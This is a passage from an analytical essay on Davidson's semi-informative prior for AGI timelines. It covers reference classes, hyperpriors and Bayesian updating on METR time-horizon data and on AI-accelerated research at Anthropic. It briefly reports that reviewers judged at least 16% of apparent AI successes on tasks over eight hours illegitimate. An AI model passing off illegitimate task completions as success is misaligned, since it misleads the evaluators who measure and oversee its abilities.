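The forecast from researcher-years is harder to update. Epoch AI publishes data on staffing at frontier AI companies, but Davidson's definition covers all AI researchers, including those at universities and smaller firms. Rapid hiring at a few companies could mean that the whole field is growing quickly or only that researchers are moving between employers.

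The missing number doesn't change the result much, however, because a change in hiring affects the accumulated total slowly. Suppose the field grew by 11% a year until 2020 and then stopped growing. Total researcher-years would still increase 2.7-fold by 2036, and with N = 300 the chance of AGI would be 4.9%. If growth instead jumped to 21% a year in 2021 and stayed there, the total would increase twelvefold and the chance would be 11.4%.

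## How much the forecast depends on the choice of cases

Growth in researchers and computing power changes how many trials each year contains, but nearly every version of Davidson's calculation takes its first-trial probability from past cases. The table applies the same rule to the first-trial probabilities from all four reference classes, counting each calendar year from 1956 as one trial and using one virtual success.

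| First-trial probability | Reference class | Kind of value | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | Goals of research fields, optimistic | Estimate | 12% | 41% |
| 1/100 | Current projects, conservative | Upper limit | 8.9% | 33% |
| 1/130 | Transformative technologies | Upper limit | 7.7% | 29% |
| 1/170 | Mathematical conjectures | Estimate | 6.4% | 26% |
| 1/300 | Goals of research fields, conservative | Estimate | 4.2% | 18% |
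| 1/300 | Current projects, aggressive | Upper limit | 4.2% | 18% |
| 1/3000 | Goals of research fields | Lower limit | 0.5% | 2.5% |

The widest disagreement is within a single class, research fields, where the highest and lowest values, 1/50 and 1/3000, give forecasts for 2036 that differ 24-fold. Estimates from different classes are much closer together. The 6.4% from conjectures, for example, is about half the higher of the two estimates from research fields and one and a half times the lower. A forecaster who looked only at research fields would therefore be almost as uncertain as one who used all four classes. The number of failures missing from the list of achievements, and how much harder AGI is than the goals on that list, affect the forecast more than the choice among the four classes.

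Two of the classes give only upper limits, so they cannot stop the forecast from falling towards zero. Without the record of research fields, only the conjectures would support a moderate probability, and Davidson considers them the least informative class. The lower limit from research fields also rests on his judgement, not on a count of successes and failures. Someone who rejects that judgement, and sees little similarity between developing AGI and resolving a conjecture, could choose a far lower value.

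Dropping an upper limit has less effect. Removing the limit from transformative technologies raises the highest permitted forecast for 2036 from 7.7% to 8.9%. Also removing the limits from current projects raises it to 12%, which is the optimistic estimate.

### When past cases matter less

With a 1956 start and one virtual success, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/(N + 79), where 1/N is the first-trial probability chosen from the past cases. The 79 comes from the 64 failures so far and the years left until 2036. When N is much larger than 79, doubling the first-trial probability almost doubles the forecast. Going from 1/2000 to 1/1000, for example, raises it from 0.8% to 1.5%. When N is smaller, the 79 matters more and doubling has less effect, so going from 1/100 to 1/50 raises the forecast by only 39%.

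Davidson illustrates this with a traveller who has had ten dry days in an unfamiliar country. If the traveller began by giving rain a 1/2 chance each day, the estimate is now 1/12, and if the traveller began at 1/50, it is now 1/60. The starting estimates differed 25-fold, but after ten days they differ fivefold.

The same thing happens with AGI, so how much the choice of cases matters depends on how many failures the forecaster counts. The table compares several ways of counting them. In the rows for computing power, X is the exchange rate between computing and research, and spending reaches $100 million by 2036.

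| How trials are counted | AGI by 2036 at 1/50 | At 1/300 | At 1/3000 | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years from 2000 | 19% | 4.8% | 0.5% | 36 |
| Calendar years from 1956 | 12% | 4.2% | 0.5% | 24 |
| Research effort, growing 11% a year | 16% | 8.0% | 1.2% | 13 |
| Computing power, X = 5 | 14% | 7.0% | 1.1% | 13 |
| Computing power, X = 1 | 16% | 13% | 4.4% | 4 |

A forecast depends most on the choice of past cases if it ignores the failures before 2000. It depends least on that choice if it counts computing power and sets X at 1, because the price of computation has fallen so far since 1956 that the accumulated failures outweigh most starting views. But that forecast depends heavily on the value of X, which is also an uncertain judgement.

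Ratios can also mislead about how much the choice of cases matters. Moving from 1/300 to 1/3000 divides the calendar-year forecast by eight but lowers it by less than four percentage points, whereas moving to 1/50 only triples it but adds eight points. The optimistic reading of the cases could therefore matter more to someone deciding how much to spend on preparing for AGI.

### Combining the classes

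Davidson informally settled on about 1/300, "perhaps higher". This is the lowest of the three estimates from his reference classes and close to the geometric mean of his preferred range, 1/1000 to 1/100, though he leaned towards the higher end of that range.

A forecaster who used a formula instead would still have to choose how to average the classes. If one class suggests 1/50, another suggests 1/1000, and the forecaster finds them equally relevant, the result depends on the averaging method.

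| Method | Resulting first-trial probability | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the first-trial probabilities | 1/95 | 9.2% | 34% |
| Average of the two forecasts | None | 6.9% | 24% |
| Geometric mean of the first-trial probabilities | 1/224 | 5.3% | 22% |
| Average of the two forecasts, with weights revised for the failure so far | None | 4.9% | 18% |
| Average of the two values of N | 1/525 | 2.6% | 12% |

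The highest forecast for 2036 is three and a half times the lowest, even though the cases and their initial weights are the same. If the forecaster believes that one of the two values is right but doesn't know which, the rules of probability require the fourth method. Davidson calls the initial set of weights a hyperprior and uses one for his final figures.

In 1956, someone using 1/50 would have given a 43% chance of no AGI by the end of 2020, and someone using 1/1000 would have given 94%. Multiplying the initially equal weights by these chances and rescaling them to add up to one gives revised weights of 32% for the optimistic value, 1/50, and 68% for the pessimistic value, 1/1000. The forecast is then 0.32 × 12.4% + 0.68 × 1.5%, or 4.9%.

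Davidson at first thought that this revision was optional. He uses an example to explain why it is necessary. A coin toss determines how a red button behaves. If the coin landed heads, each press has an 80% chance of making a popping sound, and if it landed tails, the chance is 1%. Before the first press, the chance of a pop is 40.5%. If the first press is silent, tails becomes much more likely, and the chance of a pop on the second press drops to about 14%. Someone who kept equal weights on heads and tails would still put it at 40.5%.

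Fixed weights also lead to contradictions. Suppose instead that the button either pops half the time or never pops, with equal initial weights. The chance that it never pops is 50%, so the chance of a pop in the first three presses is at most 50%. But a person with fixed weights gives each press a 25% chance of a pop, no matter how many earlier presses were silent, which implies a 58% chance of at least one pop in three presses. Anyone who bet on both sets of numbers could lose money whatever happened.

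Disagreement between reference classes therefore makes failures lower the forecast more. In 1956, the mixture of 1/50 and 1/1000 gives AGI a first-year chance of 1/95. A single rule that starts at 1/95 gives 1/159 for the next year after 64 failures, but the mixture gives 1/293. The single rule would fall that far if it used about a third of a virtual success instead of one. This supports Hájek and Strasser's suggestion that a forecaster should use fewer virtual successes when the classes disagree, but a forecaster who also revises the weights would count the same disagreement twice. Davidson noticed this overlap and estimated that adding about 0.2 virtual successes would offset it.

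Revising the weights to reflect past failures matters most when the mixture includes very optimistic values. With equal initial weights on 1/100 and 1/1000, the revision lowers the 2036 forecast from 5.2% to 4.4%. Adding 1/10 to the mixture would raise the forecast to 9.5% with fixed weights, but only to 5.4% with revised weights, because the past failures reduce the weight on 1/10 from a third to 7%.

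The same method can combine rules that count trials differently, but it shifts weight towards those with late start dates. Davidson paired the calendar-year rule with each of several others, giving both rules in a pair an initial weight of 50%. A computing rule with X = 1 and a 1956 start fell to 23%, while the evolutionary anchor, which starts late, rose to 55%. Under the anchor's assumptions, few trials had taken place by 2020, so few successes were expected. A forecaster who suspects that someone chose the late start to excuse past failures should lower the anchor's initial weight, because updating won't correct for that choice.

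The method gives a 6.8% chance of AGI by 2036 when the three estimates from the reference classes (1/50, 1/170 and 1/300) start with equal weights. Adding 1/3000 as a fourth possibility lowers this to 4.7%. The informal estimate of 4.2% is slightly cautious on these weights and corresponds to taking the most pessimistic views seriously.

Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist who reviewed the report, objected to reducing the classes to one probability. A coin known to be fair and a coin with an unknown bias both get a probability of 1/2, but a person knows much more about the first. Similarly, a single forecast does not show how much the classes disagree. Halpern preferred to keep all the forecasts, with a weight on each, and to choose the action that minimises weighted regret, where regret is how much worse an action could turn out than the best alternative.

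In his reply, Davidson gave an example in which the two approaches recommend different actions. Five forecasts have equal weight, and AGI arrives soon in only one of them. Investing in AI safety has a payoff of 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing has a payoff of 1 either way. The average payoff from investing is 0.6, so someone maximising the average would not invest. But the largest possible regret is 1 from investing and 2 from not investing, so someone following Halpern's rule would invest. One outlying reference class can thus change the recommended action even when it barely changes the average. Davidson agreed that merging the forecasts was a substantive choice, but said he had wanted to begin with the simplest version. Comparing decision rules would have required a model of the available actions and their payoffs.

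### If AGI is impossible

Davidson treats the possibility that nobody can ever build AGI as a separate hypothesis. Because this hypothesis predicts failure with certainty, it becomes more probable every year that AGI doesn't arrive. The table uses calendar years from 1956.

| First-trial probability if AGI is possible | By 2036, no weight on impossibility | By 2036, 10% initial weight | By 2036, 20% initial weight | Weight on impossibility in 2020, from 20% |
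|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 21% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 23% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 7.6% | 6.3% | 29% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 9.9% | 7.9% | 37% |
| 1/10 | 18% | 9.5% | 5.9% | 67% |

Allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible mainly lowers the forecast by roughly the share of probability assigned to impossibility, if the assumed first-year chance of AGI is pessimistic. The reduction is much larger for optimistic values. If AGI were possible and had a 1/10 chance in its first year, 64 years without it would be very surprising, so impossibility becomes the best explanation. Choosing more optimistic cases can therefore lower the forecast.

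Giving some initial weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible lowers the maximum probability of AGI by 2036. That maximum is 20% if AGI is certain to be possible, 11% with a 10% initial weight on impossibility, and 8.2% with a 20% weight. The 8.2% maximum occurs when the first-trial probability is about 1/33.

Davidson finds the jump from 20% to 67% implausible. He considers this a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20 and a weak reason to keep it below 1/100. A forecaster could instead accept the jump, reasoning that people who expected AGI within a decade should by now doubt whether it is possible.

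Past cases could also inform the initial weight, which Davidson chose by intuition. In Japan's surveys, about 30% of topics stayed unrealised. Using that share as the initial weight would lower the forecast at 1/300 from 4.2% to 2.8%, though the share is probably too high.

### What lies behind 1%, 8% and 18%

Davidson's final forecasts combine all these choices. Each of the three uses a hyperprior with the following settings.

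| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability per calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Start date | 1956 | 85% early, 15% late | 20% early, 80% late |
| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on research effort | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on computing power | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
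| Yearly growth in research effort | 7% | 11% | 16% |
| Cost of the largest training run by 2036 | Not used | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The past cases affect only the first row directly. The next table pairs each first-trial probability with each set of remaining choices, to separate the influence of the past cases from that of the other settings. In that table, half of the computing weight goes to the evolutionary anchor, as in Davidson's central and high settings, and the other half goes to the exchange rate with X = 5.

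| AGI by 2036 | Other settings low | Other settings central | Other settings high |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability 1/1000 | 1.4% | 4.3% | 7.5% |
| First-trial probability 1/300 | 3.7% | 7.2% | 12% |
| First-trial probability 1/100 | 6.7% | 10% | 18% |

The diagonal values, which run from 1.4% to 18%, are close to the 1.3%, 7.5% and 18% that Davidson reports before rounding. Varying the first-trial probability, with the other settings at their central values, changes the forecast from 4.3% to 10%, a factor of 2.4. Varying the other settings, with the first-trial probability at 1/300, changes it from 3.7% to 12%, a factor of 3.4. The forecast in the highest corner is 13 times the forecast in the lowest, and the first-trial probability and the other settings each account for about half of that increase.

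The central 8% also includes a contribution from the evolutionary anchor, which doesn't use past research projects. This anchor has only 15% of the initial weight but contributes 2.8 of the 7.2 percentage points. If the past cases had implied no chance of AGI, the central settings would still give about a 2% chance by 2036.

Other inputs have little effect on Davidson's central result of 7.3%. Using half a virtual success lowers it to 6.6%, and starting the calendar-year and research-effort rules in 2000 raises it to 7.4%.

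The past cases have more influence on the forecast for 2100. The reference classes alone gave a central estimate of 18%, with a range of 7% to 33%, while the final estimate was 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%. Counting research effort and computing power roughly doubles the central forecast for 2036 but adds only two percentage points for 2100. One reason is that Davidson assumes slower growth after 2036, with research expanding at the typical 4.3% a year and spending on the largest training run staying constant.

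### Classes the reviewers proposed

The four classes might agree because Davidson happened to choose four that do. His reviewers proposed several others, which he listed in a note without working out what they would imply.

Ancient ambitions give the most pessimistic forecast. The note lists immortality, teleportation, mind control, soothsaying, turning lead into gold cheaply, and flying to the moon, and only the last has been achieved. Six ambitions pursued since 5000 BC add up to about 42,000 years with one success, which would put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 0.04%. With Davidson's lower weights for ancient years, the total falls to between 1,170 and 1,650 trials, and the forecast rises to about 1%. Even this forecast is hard to apply to AGI, because for most of that time people wished for these things but did no research that could have achieved them.

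Choosing hard business problems as the cases would have the opposite effect. Nobody has compiled a list of them, and the phrase could cover anything from planning a delivery route to creating a new industry. If companies solved half of them within ten years, the first-trial probability would be 1/11 and the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 18%. If they solved half within five years, the chance would be 19%, so the exact success rate makes little difference this close to the 20% ceiling.

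The time from a technology's conception to its realisation is easier to estimate, because both dates are often known. The table gives eight well-known cases, three of which were still unfinished at the end of 2020.

| Technology | First proposal | First working version | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmable computer | 1837 (Charles Babbage) | 1945 | 108 |
| Fixed-wing aeroplane | 1799 (George Cayley) | 1903 | 104 |
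| Television | 1884 (Paul Nipkow) | 1926 | 42 |
| Geostationary satellite | 1945 (Arthur C. Clarke) | 1964 | 19 |
| Nuclear chain reaction | 1933 (Leo Szilard) | 1942 | 9 |
| Space elevator | 1895 (Konstantin Tsiolkovsky) | None | 125 |
| Fusion power | About 1950 | None | 70 |
| Practical quantum computer | About 1980 | None | 40 |

That is five successes in 517 years, or one every 103 years. A first-trial probability of 1/103 implies an 8.8% chance of AGI by 2036. Leaving out the unfinished cases would raise the forecast to 12%. But famous ideas are mostly ones that worked. Adding ten forgotten proposals that stayed unbuilt for a century each would lower the rate to 1/303 and the forecast to 4.2%. That rate is almost exactly Davidson's central value.

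This class also changes the start date, because if other technologies are timed from their conception, AGI should be too. Counting from 1950, when Alan Turing asked whether machines could think, gives 8.5%. Counting from about 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent reasoning with symbols, gives 3.3%. A forecaster who took the rate from this class but kept the 1956 start without asking when people first conceived of AGI would be timing AGI differently from the other technologies.

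Halpern also suggested looking at related forecasting problems, such as estimates of how likely disasters are and economists' work on breakthroughs. He found the conjecture data more useful than Davidson did. Solving a conjecture may be neither necessary nor sufficient for AGI, but he thought the data were relevant to how often breakthroughs occur, depending on what counts as one.

The reviewers' classes give estimates from about 1% to 18%, a wider range than the 4.2% to 12% from Davidson's own classes. The choice of class can therefore matter nearly as much as how the forecaster interprets it. This choice looks less important in Davidson's report partly because he left out the extremes.

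### Adjusting the inputs to the answer

Davidson writes that he sometimes used his view of what forecast would be reasonable to constrain the inputs. For example, he preferred 1/300 partly because its hundred-year forecast felt right, and he rejected values above 1/20 because they made it too likely that AGI is impossible. He was aiming for "reflective equilibrium", the philosophical term for adjusting general principles and particular judgements until they agree.

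The practice is hard to avoid, because few people have a direct sense of a first-trial probability. A commenter on Epoch AI's explanation of the method objected that AI research had no clear "first trial", and that no sensible probability could be given for one. Davidson mostly avoids this problem by asking how likely AGI was within the first fifty or hundred years, then calculating the yearly value from the answer. That answer is still a judgement about AGI itself, which the past cases only inform. To the extent that the forecast reflects what he already thought reasonable, it is not independent evidence for that view.

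Davidson probably did not choose his cases to make AGI seem closer. Matching the median time of the listed achievements gives a 10% chance of AGI by 2036, and the conjecture data give 6% to 8%. His central value gives 4.2%, so his judgements lowered the forecast. They may not have lowered it enough, because the list of achievements leaves out failures.

The ways of counting trials deserve more suspicion. Davidson notes that his estimate rose each time he changed the definition of a trial, from calendar years to research effort and then to computing power. Halpern suspected that Davidson had come up with more factors the longer he thought about the problem, and guessed that ten smart people would find others. Some of those might have lowered the forecast. Davidson accepted that the report probably leaves out such considerations and described it as one perspective on when AGI will arrive.

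Robin Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) begins with a related complaint that some mathematical papers make readers dig for key assumptions scattered throughout the text. In an ideal paper, the abstract and introduction state the assumptions and conclusions, so a reader who trusts the authors can skip the rest. The opening summary of Davidson's published report does list the first-trial probabilities and weights, but the reasons for choosing 1/300, including the division by three for missing failures, are in a separate supplement.

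Davidson later wrote that the criticisms from Hájek and Strasser and from Halpern were mostly about overly precise numbers and the use of a single probability, not whether the estimate was too high or too low. This offers limited reassurance about the choice of cases, because a reviewer who thinks the inputs are too uncertain to support one number has no particular reason to call that number too high.

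A better check would use cases chosen by someone who did not know what result they would produce. For future work, Davidson proposes listing the central aims of research fields and counting how many were achieved, collecting ambitious predictions from about 1850 to 1920 and counting how many came true, and using the pace at which jobs have been automated. He would also like to test whether his method would have given well-calibrated forecasts for the technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter most in the twentieth century. This last test would be convincing only if the forecasters set their first-trial probabilities without using what they know about events after 1920.

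## How much weight such a prior deserves beside direct evidence about AI

A semi-informative prior leaves out everything people have learned from watching AI systems improve. That evidence has become far more informative since 2021, so leaving it out matters more now.

### When leaving out evidence helps

Davidson says his method can apply to a goal without being worth using for it. If Apple has announced the release date of the next iPhone, for example, a prior based on past products adds nothing. The method is most useful when the evidence it leaves out is unreliable or hard to interpret.

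A semi-informative prior is less useful when forecasters can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving. The number of transistors on a chip rose at a fairly steady rate for decades, so forecasters could better predict when it would pass some threshold by extending the trend than by studying other technologies. The prior also adds little when a goal has clear precursors, as a settlement on Mars would.

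In 2021 there was no agreed way to measure how far AI was from AGI. Davidson thought AI systems were still far from matching people at running a company, writing a novel or conducting scientific research, and that forecasters should therefore lower the prior's probabilities for the next few years. He thought surveys of AI researchers and Cotra's report on biological anchors were reasons to raise them. Economic history could support either change. Output per person in the United States has grown steadily for 150 years, which makes a sudden acceleration seem unlikely, but several models of world output over much longer periods predict one this century.

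By 2026 forecasters had better measurements and some possible precursors. They still did not know what score on any test would correspond to AGI.

### Six more years without AGI

With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success, the calendar-year rule has a simple form for a fixed deadline. After n years of failure since 1956, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is:

(80 − n)/379

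The prior's probability of AGI by 2036 can rise only if AGI arrives. Each year without AGI lowers it by 1/379, or about a quarter of a percentage point. It was 4.2% at the end of 2020 and will be 10/379, or 2.6%, at the end of 2026 if nobody has built AGI by then.

The rule's forecast for the following ten years was 2.7% at the end of 2020 and will be 2.6% at the end of 2026, even though AI systems improved greatly in between.

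Davidson's central estimate, which also counts research effort and computing power, falls faster. In 2021 he suggested that readers who thought AGI was clearly more than five years away could add the assumption that it would not arrive by 2025. This lowered his estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. This drop implies that his settings gave AGI about a 3.6% chance of arriving in those five years. The assumption relied on excluded evidence at the time, but it is now part of the record of failure to develop AGI.

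### Measurements of AI performance

One widely used measure is the time horizon, which comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs AI systems on the tasks and fits a curve that predicts a system's success rate from the human time. The system's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A system with a two-hour horizon is therefore predicted to succeed half the time on tasks that take the professionals two hours, however long the system itself takes.

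*METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's own fit shows horizons doubling about every 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days. That is roughly sevenfold growth a year.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. At METR's fitted rate, horizons would reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, in the autumn of 2028.

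This resembles the transistor forecast, except that no time horizon is equivalent to AGI. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most jobs involve other people and knowledge built up over months. AI systems also do worse on messier tasks. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. But it found similar exponential trends in other areas, and if horizons there also double every 129 days, an area whose horizon is a thousandth of software's is only about three and a half years behind.

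The measure also becomes less reliable as systems improve. METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Metavert reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate. Many of the newest models have no published figure.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Another possible precursor is AI that accelerates its own development. METR staff studied this at Anthropic for eleven weeks, using internal data and about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises their main finding that, since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of a general index of AI capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

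Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by July.

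The calendar-year rule could include this acceleration as extra trials. If research moved twice as fast from 2027, the ten years to 2036 would count as twenty, and the chance of AGI would rise from 2.6% to 5.1%. Even tenfold acceleration would raise it only to 21%. The chance rises this little because the rule still gives each trial the low probability of success expected of a project that may take centuries. Evidence that AI can already do much of the research also bears on how much of the project remains, which extra trials do not capture.

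### How strong the evidence must be

Bayes' theorem gives a way to add this evidence to the prior. In terms of odds, it is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if AGI arrives by 2036 than if it does not. A probability of 10/379 means odds of 10 to 369, or about 1 to 37. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 37 would therefore raise the probability to 50%.

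The table gives the ratios needed for other starting points and conclusions. The first three rows use the calendar-year rule and assume no AGI by the end of 2026. The last row uses Davidson's central estimate and assumes no AGI by the end of 2025.

| Starting point | AGI by 2036 | Ratio to reach 10% | To reach 25% | To reach 50% | To reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability 1/50 | 7.8% | 1.3 | 4 | 12 | 107 |
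| First-trial probability 1/300 | 2.6% | 4.1 | 12 | 37 | 332 |
| First-trial probability 1/3000 | 0.3% | 34 | 102 | 307 | 2,762 |
| Davidson's central estimate | 4.6% | 2.3 | 7 | 21 | 187 |

The choice of past cases still matters. Someone who reads the record of research fields optimistically needs a ratio of 12 to reach 50%, while someone who reads it very pessimistically needs a ratio of 307.

It is hard to judge directly whether current evidence has a ratio of 37, because "no AGI by 2036" covers very different possibilities. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the rule gives AGI a 79% chance of taking more than another century. Today's AI systems would be very surprising if AGI were that far away, but much less surprising if it arrived in 2042, since the world in 2026 would probably look much the same whether AGI was ten or sixteen years away.

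Suppose the evidence supports AGI by 2060 over any later date but does not distinguish between dates before 2060. The table shows how this evidence would change the 2.6% forecast.

| How many times likelier the evidence is if AGI arrives by 2060 | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 2.6% |
| 10 | 15% |
| 100 | 28% |
| Evidence rules out any later date | 31% |

A factor between 10 and 100 seems defensible, which would put the chance of AGI by 2036 at roughly 15% to 28%. AI systems can complete software tasks that take professionals many hours, they have proved major open conjectures, and they appear to be speeding up the research that produces them. As recently as 2021, Davidson listed scientific research among the tasks at which AI was far behind.

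To reach 50%, the evidence would have to rule out everything after about 2047 or favour the next ten years over the following decades. Research acceleration is the best candidate for such evidence, because a self-reinforcing process could shorten the remaining time a lot. But published estimates of the acceleration vary widely, and a forecaster has to assume that it will continue.

Forecasters can also overstate the evidence by counting it several times. Three independent findings with a likelihood ratio of 4 each would have a combined ratio of 64. Longer time horizons, faster research and new mathematical proofs all partly reflect the same improvement in AI models, so their combined ratio is smaller than the product of their separate ratios. Expert forecasts add little, since the experts have seen the same results.

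Another mistake is to enter a confident forecast into the updating formula. Suppose someone is 90% sure that AGI will arrive by 2060, chooses the formula's inputs to match, and restarts the count of failures in 2027. The formula then gives a 51% chance of AGI within four years because it has a long tail.

### Forecasts that use the evidence

Published forecasts that do consider AI's abilities mostly expect AGI much sooner than the prior does, but they concern different milestones.

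AI Impacts surveyed 738 machine learning researchers in 2022 about when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This milestone is harder than AGI because it includes physical work. When the group repeated the survey a year later, the expected wait was about 30% shorter. Forecasters on the platform Metaculus predict when a system will pass a fixed set of tests. Their average expected wait fell from about 50 years to about five within five years.

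Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records in prediction contests, considered when an AI system would pass a demanding version of the Turing test. In this version, judges try to distinguish the system from a highly capable person who can consult experts. Ege Erdil, who helped develop the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule, forecast when AI would fully automate remote work.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who criticised loose uses of "outside view" in 2021, now works at the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts and scenarios. His forecasting milestone is AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is close to Davidson's definition of AGI but has no condition about cost.

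| Forecast | Made in | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | 2022 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2059 |
| Metaculus | 2022 | A fixed set of tests | 2039 |
| Samotsvety | 2023 | Demanding Turing test | 2043 |
| Erdil | 2025 | All remote work | 2045 |
| *METR Time Horizons* | 2026 | AGI | About 2029 |
| Kokotajlo | 2026 | Top experts' level at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
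| Calendar-year rule, 1/300 | End of 2026 | AGI | 2395 |

Kokotajlo's forecast is much less certain than its median suggests. He gives about a 76% chance that the milestone comes by the end of 2036 and a 10% chance that it comes after 2050. To reach 76% from the calendar-year rule's 2.6%, a forecaster would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 117. If that evidence favoured early dates only by ruling out late ones, it would have to rule out every date after about 2040.

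### How Karnofsky and Epoch AI used the prior

In *AI Timelines*, his 2021 summary of the arguments, Karnofsky separated forecasts of transformative AI from what he called angles on the burden of proof. The forecasts were a survey of AI researchers and Cotra's report. He grouped Davidson's prior with the burden-of-proof angles, along with studies of economic growth and of past hype about AI.

That group also included the argument that this century is unlikely to be the most important in history because there are so many centuries. Karnofsky calculated that this argument alone could put the starting probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. He used Davidson's prior to help answer such arguments.

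The prior did little to lower Karnofsky's own probabilities. He gave transformative AI about a 50% chance by 2060, which matches the survey and is close to Cotra's result, while Davidson's central figure was 13%. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky’s AI timelines*, an outside review, found his probabilities reasonable given the technical reports he cited, but it checked only his reading of those reports and cannot show whether they were right.

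Epoch AI gave the prior a more direct role in a 2023 review of ten forecasts. It asked its staff how likely each model was to be essentially accurate and averaged their answers. Cotra's model received half the weight and Davidson's received 28%, the most of any outside-view model. Three other models shared the rest. Staff disagreed a lot, and individual weights for Davidson's model included 8%, 15% and 50%.

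The weighted average put the chance of transformative AI or AGI by 2050 at 27%. Recalculating from the rounded weights gives 29%, and leaving out Davidson's model raises that to 36%. Including this prior, at more than a quarter of the weight, therefore lowered the forecast by about seven percentage points.

Averaging treats the prior as an alternative to Cotra's model, although Davidson intended it as a starting point for an update. If Davidson's model gets 28% of the weight, the averaged probability can't exceed 72% plus a small contribution from the prior, however convincing the other models become. Updating from the prior has no such limit, because enough evidence can outweigh it completely.

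Epoch AI partly recognised this by separating the models from judgement-based forecasts, which it described as roughly "posterior-forming". The judgement-based forecasts had a combined median of 2045, compared with 2089 for the models. Epoch AI thought most of these forecasters relied on recent progress in machine learning. Samotsvety's forecast was much earlier than its previous one, largely because its members had moved from outside-view to inside-view models.

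### Whether funders relied on it too much

Some people in AI safety complained that grant-makers gave Davidson's report far too much weight. One argument was that the method had failed its first test. A similar prior should have applied to passing the Turing test, which was also an ambitious goal of AI research, but language models reached human-like conversation much sooner than such a prior would suggest.

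The size of this failure depends on the inputs. With a 1956 start and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the rule would have given a 0.8% chance of success between 2021 and 2023. A first-trial probability of 1/50 would have raised that to 2.6%, so success in those years would have been a surprise either way. But the critics chose this goal after it had apparently succeeded, and a fair test would also count ambitious goals that remained unmet, such as fusion power. The argument is stronger as a point about relevance, because the Turing test has much more in common with AGI than steam engines do. Its early success should therefore affect the AGI forecast more than another case from the list would.

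*Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* makes a broader complaint about Open Philanthropy, asking whether people who expected AI in less than about thirty years had any real power over large amounts of its funding before the release of ChatGPT. If they did not, Davidson's prior is unlikely to be the main reason, because its median date was later than 2100, whereas Karnofsky's was about 2060, close to the survey and to Cotra's report. The prior may still have made a date around 2060 feel bold when it was cautious.

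Davidson warned readers that his figures were not all-things-considered probabilities. A funder who used 8% as a final forecast would have ignored that warning.

### What the prior still adds

Critics can reasonably object that the prior excludes the best evidence available to a forecaster in 2026. Updating it requires a likelihood ratio, which is itself a rough judgement, so the result may be no more reliable than a direct estimate of the final probability. It may be less reliable if people update too little from a starting number that looks precise.

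The calculation is useful because it shows how strong the evidence must be to justify a forecast. Without a prior, it is easy to go straight from an impressive graph to a confident date. Someone who gives AGI a 90% chance by 2036 must either defend a likelihood ratio in the hundreds or explain why the initial probability of success should have been higher than 1/300.

A semi-informative prior would have been useful during the period of greatest optimism about AI, which Karnofsky dates to 1956–1973. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. At the end of that year, the calendar-year rule with a first-trial probability of 1/300 would have given AGI a 6% chance of arriving over the next twenty years. The rule gave the better forecast, although it uses far less information about AI than Simon had.

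The example does not show that the rule would beat experts now. Simon was extrapolating from programs that could prove simple theorems, and he had no long record of measured progress. A rule that always gives low probabilities will look good as long as the event has not happened.

Possible groupthink is another reason to keep the prior. Many AI forecasters read the same work and talk to each other, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems. A calculation from past research projects is at least partly independent of their views. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* keeps some probability on dates after 2045 for a related reason, which it calls the outside view. It uses the term to mean deferring to some thoughtful people who expect slow progress, rather than reasoning from past cases.

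### Davidson's later work

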